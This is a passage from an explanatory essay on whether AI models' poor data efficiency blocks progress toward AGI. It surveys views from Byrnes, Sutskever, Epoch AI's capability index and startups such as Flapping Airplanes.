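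Other writers doubt that automated research would speed itself up so much. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model, each improvement leads to a further one k times its size, and the loop sustains itself only if k is at least 1. If Naam's estimate translates directly into this model, k is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and all the later improvements together add only 11 to 25 percent to the first. That would rule out an explosion, but the plan to fix data efficiency doesn't depend on one. A single better learning method would be enough, whether automated researchers found it in a month or in ten years.

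Reed's objection is more relevant here. He argues that isolated researchers can't tell whether they have improved at something they have no access to. To compare two methods of continual learning, for example, they would need a varied set of real problems. Without those, they would mistake higher benchmark scores for general progress. As evidence that scores and progress can differ, he notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark.

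However, data efficiency may be easier to study in isolation than Reed's argument implies. Researchers can take any large collection of text, hide most of it, and see how well a model learns from the rest. BabyLM already works this way, and Atari 100k sets a similar limit for games. The experiments are cheap, the scores are clear, and the data already exists, so automated researchers could run thousands of them. But methods that do best on small collections may not help at full size, or may help with text and puzzle games but not with managing a warehouse. Checking this would take a few expensive tests, some of them outside the data centre.

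### A steady capability index

If inefficient learning were already holding AI back, progress should have slowed as developers moved more of their training to RL. A commenter on the LessWrong essay notes that RL with checkable answers became a central part of training for every leading model during 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which shows no sign of a slowdown during this shift. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score had grown about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before.

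That is evidence against the expectation that RL progress would have stalled by now, but it doesn't refute the fourth premise. Benchmarks mostly consist of well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, which are the tasks RL trains for. Ord predicted narrow gains of this kind, so the index would rise steadily whether or not he was right.

Scores can also rise at a constant pace while the computation needed for each point grows. Suppose developers had to use four times as much computation each year to gain 16 points a year. Each point would then take about 9 percent more computation than the one before, and progress would slow as soon as computation stopped quadrupling each year. The index doesn't include the amount of data or computation behind each score, so a developer that had become more efficient could have the same scores as one that had only used more data or computation.

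The index finds a roughly steady pace and METR's study finds a doubling, but both could be right. Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, while METR studied a single company, which could speed up without moving the frontier by the same amount. Neither measures how many cases a model needs to learn an unfamiliar job, which is what the fourth premise is about.

### Who accepts which premise

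The table shows where the main participants stand on the last three premises. It leaves out the claim that RL learns little from each attempt, because they hardly disagree about it.

| | People need far less experience | The reason is the method of learning | AGI requires similar efficiency | What they expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as he uses the term | A better algorithm that could run on little hardware |
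| Bouchard | Yes | Yes | Yes | AGI is not close |
| LessWrong reply | Less often than it seems | Mostly not | No | Known techniques and more computation close most of the gap |
| Sutskever | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the system he wants to build | New research, not only larger models |
| Flapping Airplanes | Yes | Yes | Its investors suggest so | New training methods that need far less data |
| Dwarkesh | Yes | Yes | Not as a first step | Automated research solves the problem |

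Byrnes and Bouchard agree on every premise but expect different futures, because the argument doesn't determine how hard the missing method will be to find. A commenter on the LessWrong essay points out that somebody could invent a prototype at any time, and that developers could scale it up within a year, as they did with RL in 2025. The same commenter thinks that enlarging current models from ten trillion weights to a quadrillion would probably produce AGI without any breakthrough, but that this "hobbled" AGI would learn deep skills slowly and so wouldn't quickly lead to superintelligence. On this view, general intelligence doesn't require human data efficiency, but efficiency strongly affects how soon superintelligence follows.

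The main practical disagreement between Byrnes and his critic is over how much hardware it would take to train an AGI. If one gaming GPU were enough, governments couldn't control AGI development by watching large data centres. The critic, replying on LessWrong, estimates that training would take at least a thousand times more computing power than the best consumer GPU provides. He argues that nearly every known way to save data uses more computation, so a very efficient learner should need a lot of computation to train. Byrnes answers that he bases his hardware estimate mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, not on sample efficiency. Showing that people's efficiency has ordinary explanations would therefore weaken his case only slightly.

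Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and head of Safe Superintelligence, describes the problem as one of generalisation, or how well a lesson carries over to new situations. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice but has a less successful career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours. A model that generalises poorly needs more training data because its developer must supply examples of every variation that a person would work out alone.

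In that interview, Sutskever described the goal as something like a very capable 15-year-old who can learn whatever work is needed, rather than a system that already knows every job. If that is the goal, efficient learning is required, because it is most of what such a system would offer. But his comparison with the two students is only an illustration, and it leaves open whether a third student, who practised for 10,000 hours in each of a thousand subjects, would do badly at anything an employer wanted.

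Several new companies are trying to close the gap directly. Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith founded Flapping Airplanes in San Francisco in late 2025, and it raised $180 million in January 2026. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. It is considering new training objectives and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. It has no product, but in October it raised another $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*.

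The founders and their backers give different reasons for the investment. GV's *Better Wings*, an investor's statement, presents Flapping Airplanes as a bet that true intelligence requires new approaches and not just larger clusters of chips, which is close to the fourth premise. Asher Spector gave a commercial reason in October. He said demand for AI will exceed the supply of chips and data, so a company that needs less of both will find customers. His reason would hold even if current methods could reach AGI on their own. GV also notes that some of the company's backers have funded the established laboratories too, which suggests that they are hedging between the two approaches.

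Flapping Airplanes' estimate is close to the ratio between the text that models read and the words that a person hears and reads by adulthood. If the estimate comes from that ratio, it has the same problems as other comparisons based on word counts. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, has the more modest goal of building models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience, which Tworek considers essential for AGI. A hundredfold improvement would still leave people at least a thousand times more efficient if Flapping Airplanes is right about the size of the gap, but it could be enough to close the remaining gap if the LessWrong reply is right that most of the difference comes from unfair comparisons.
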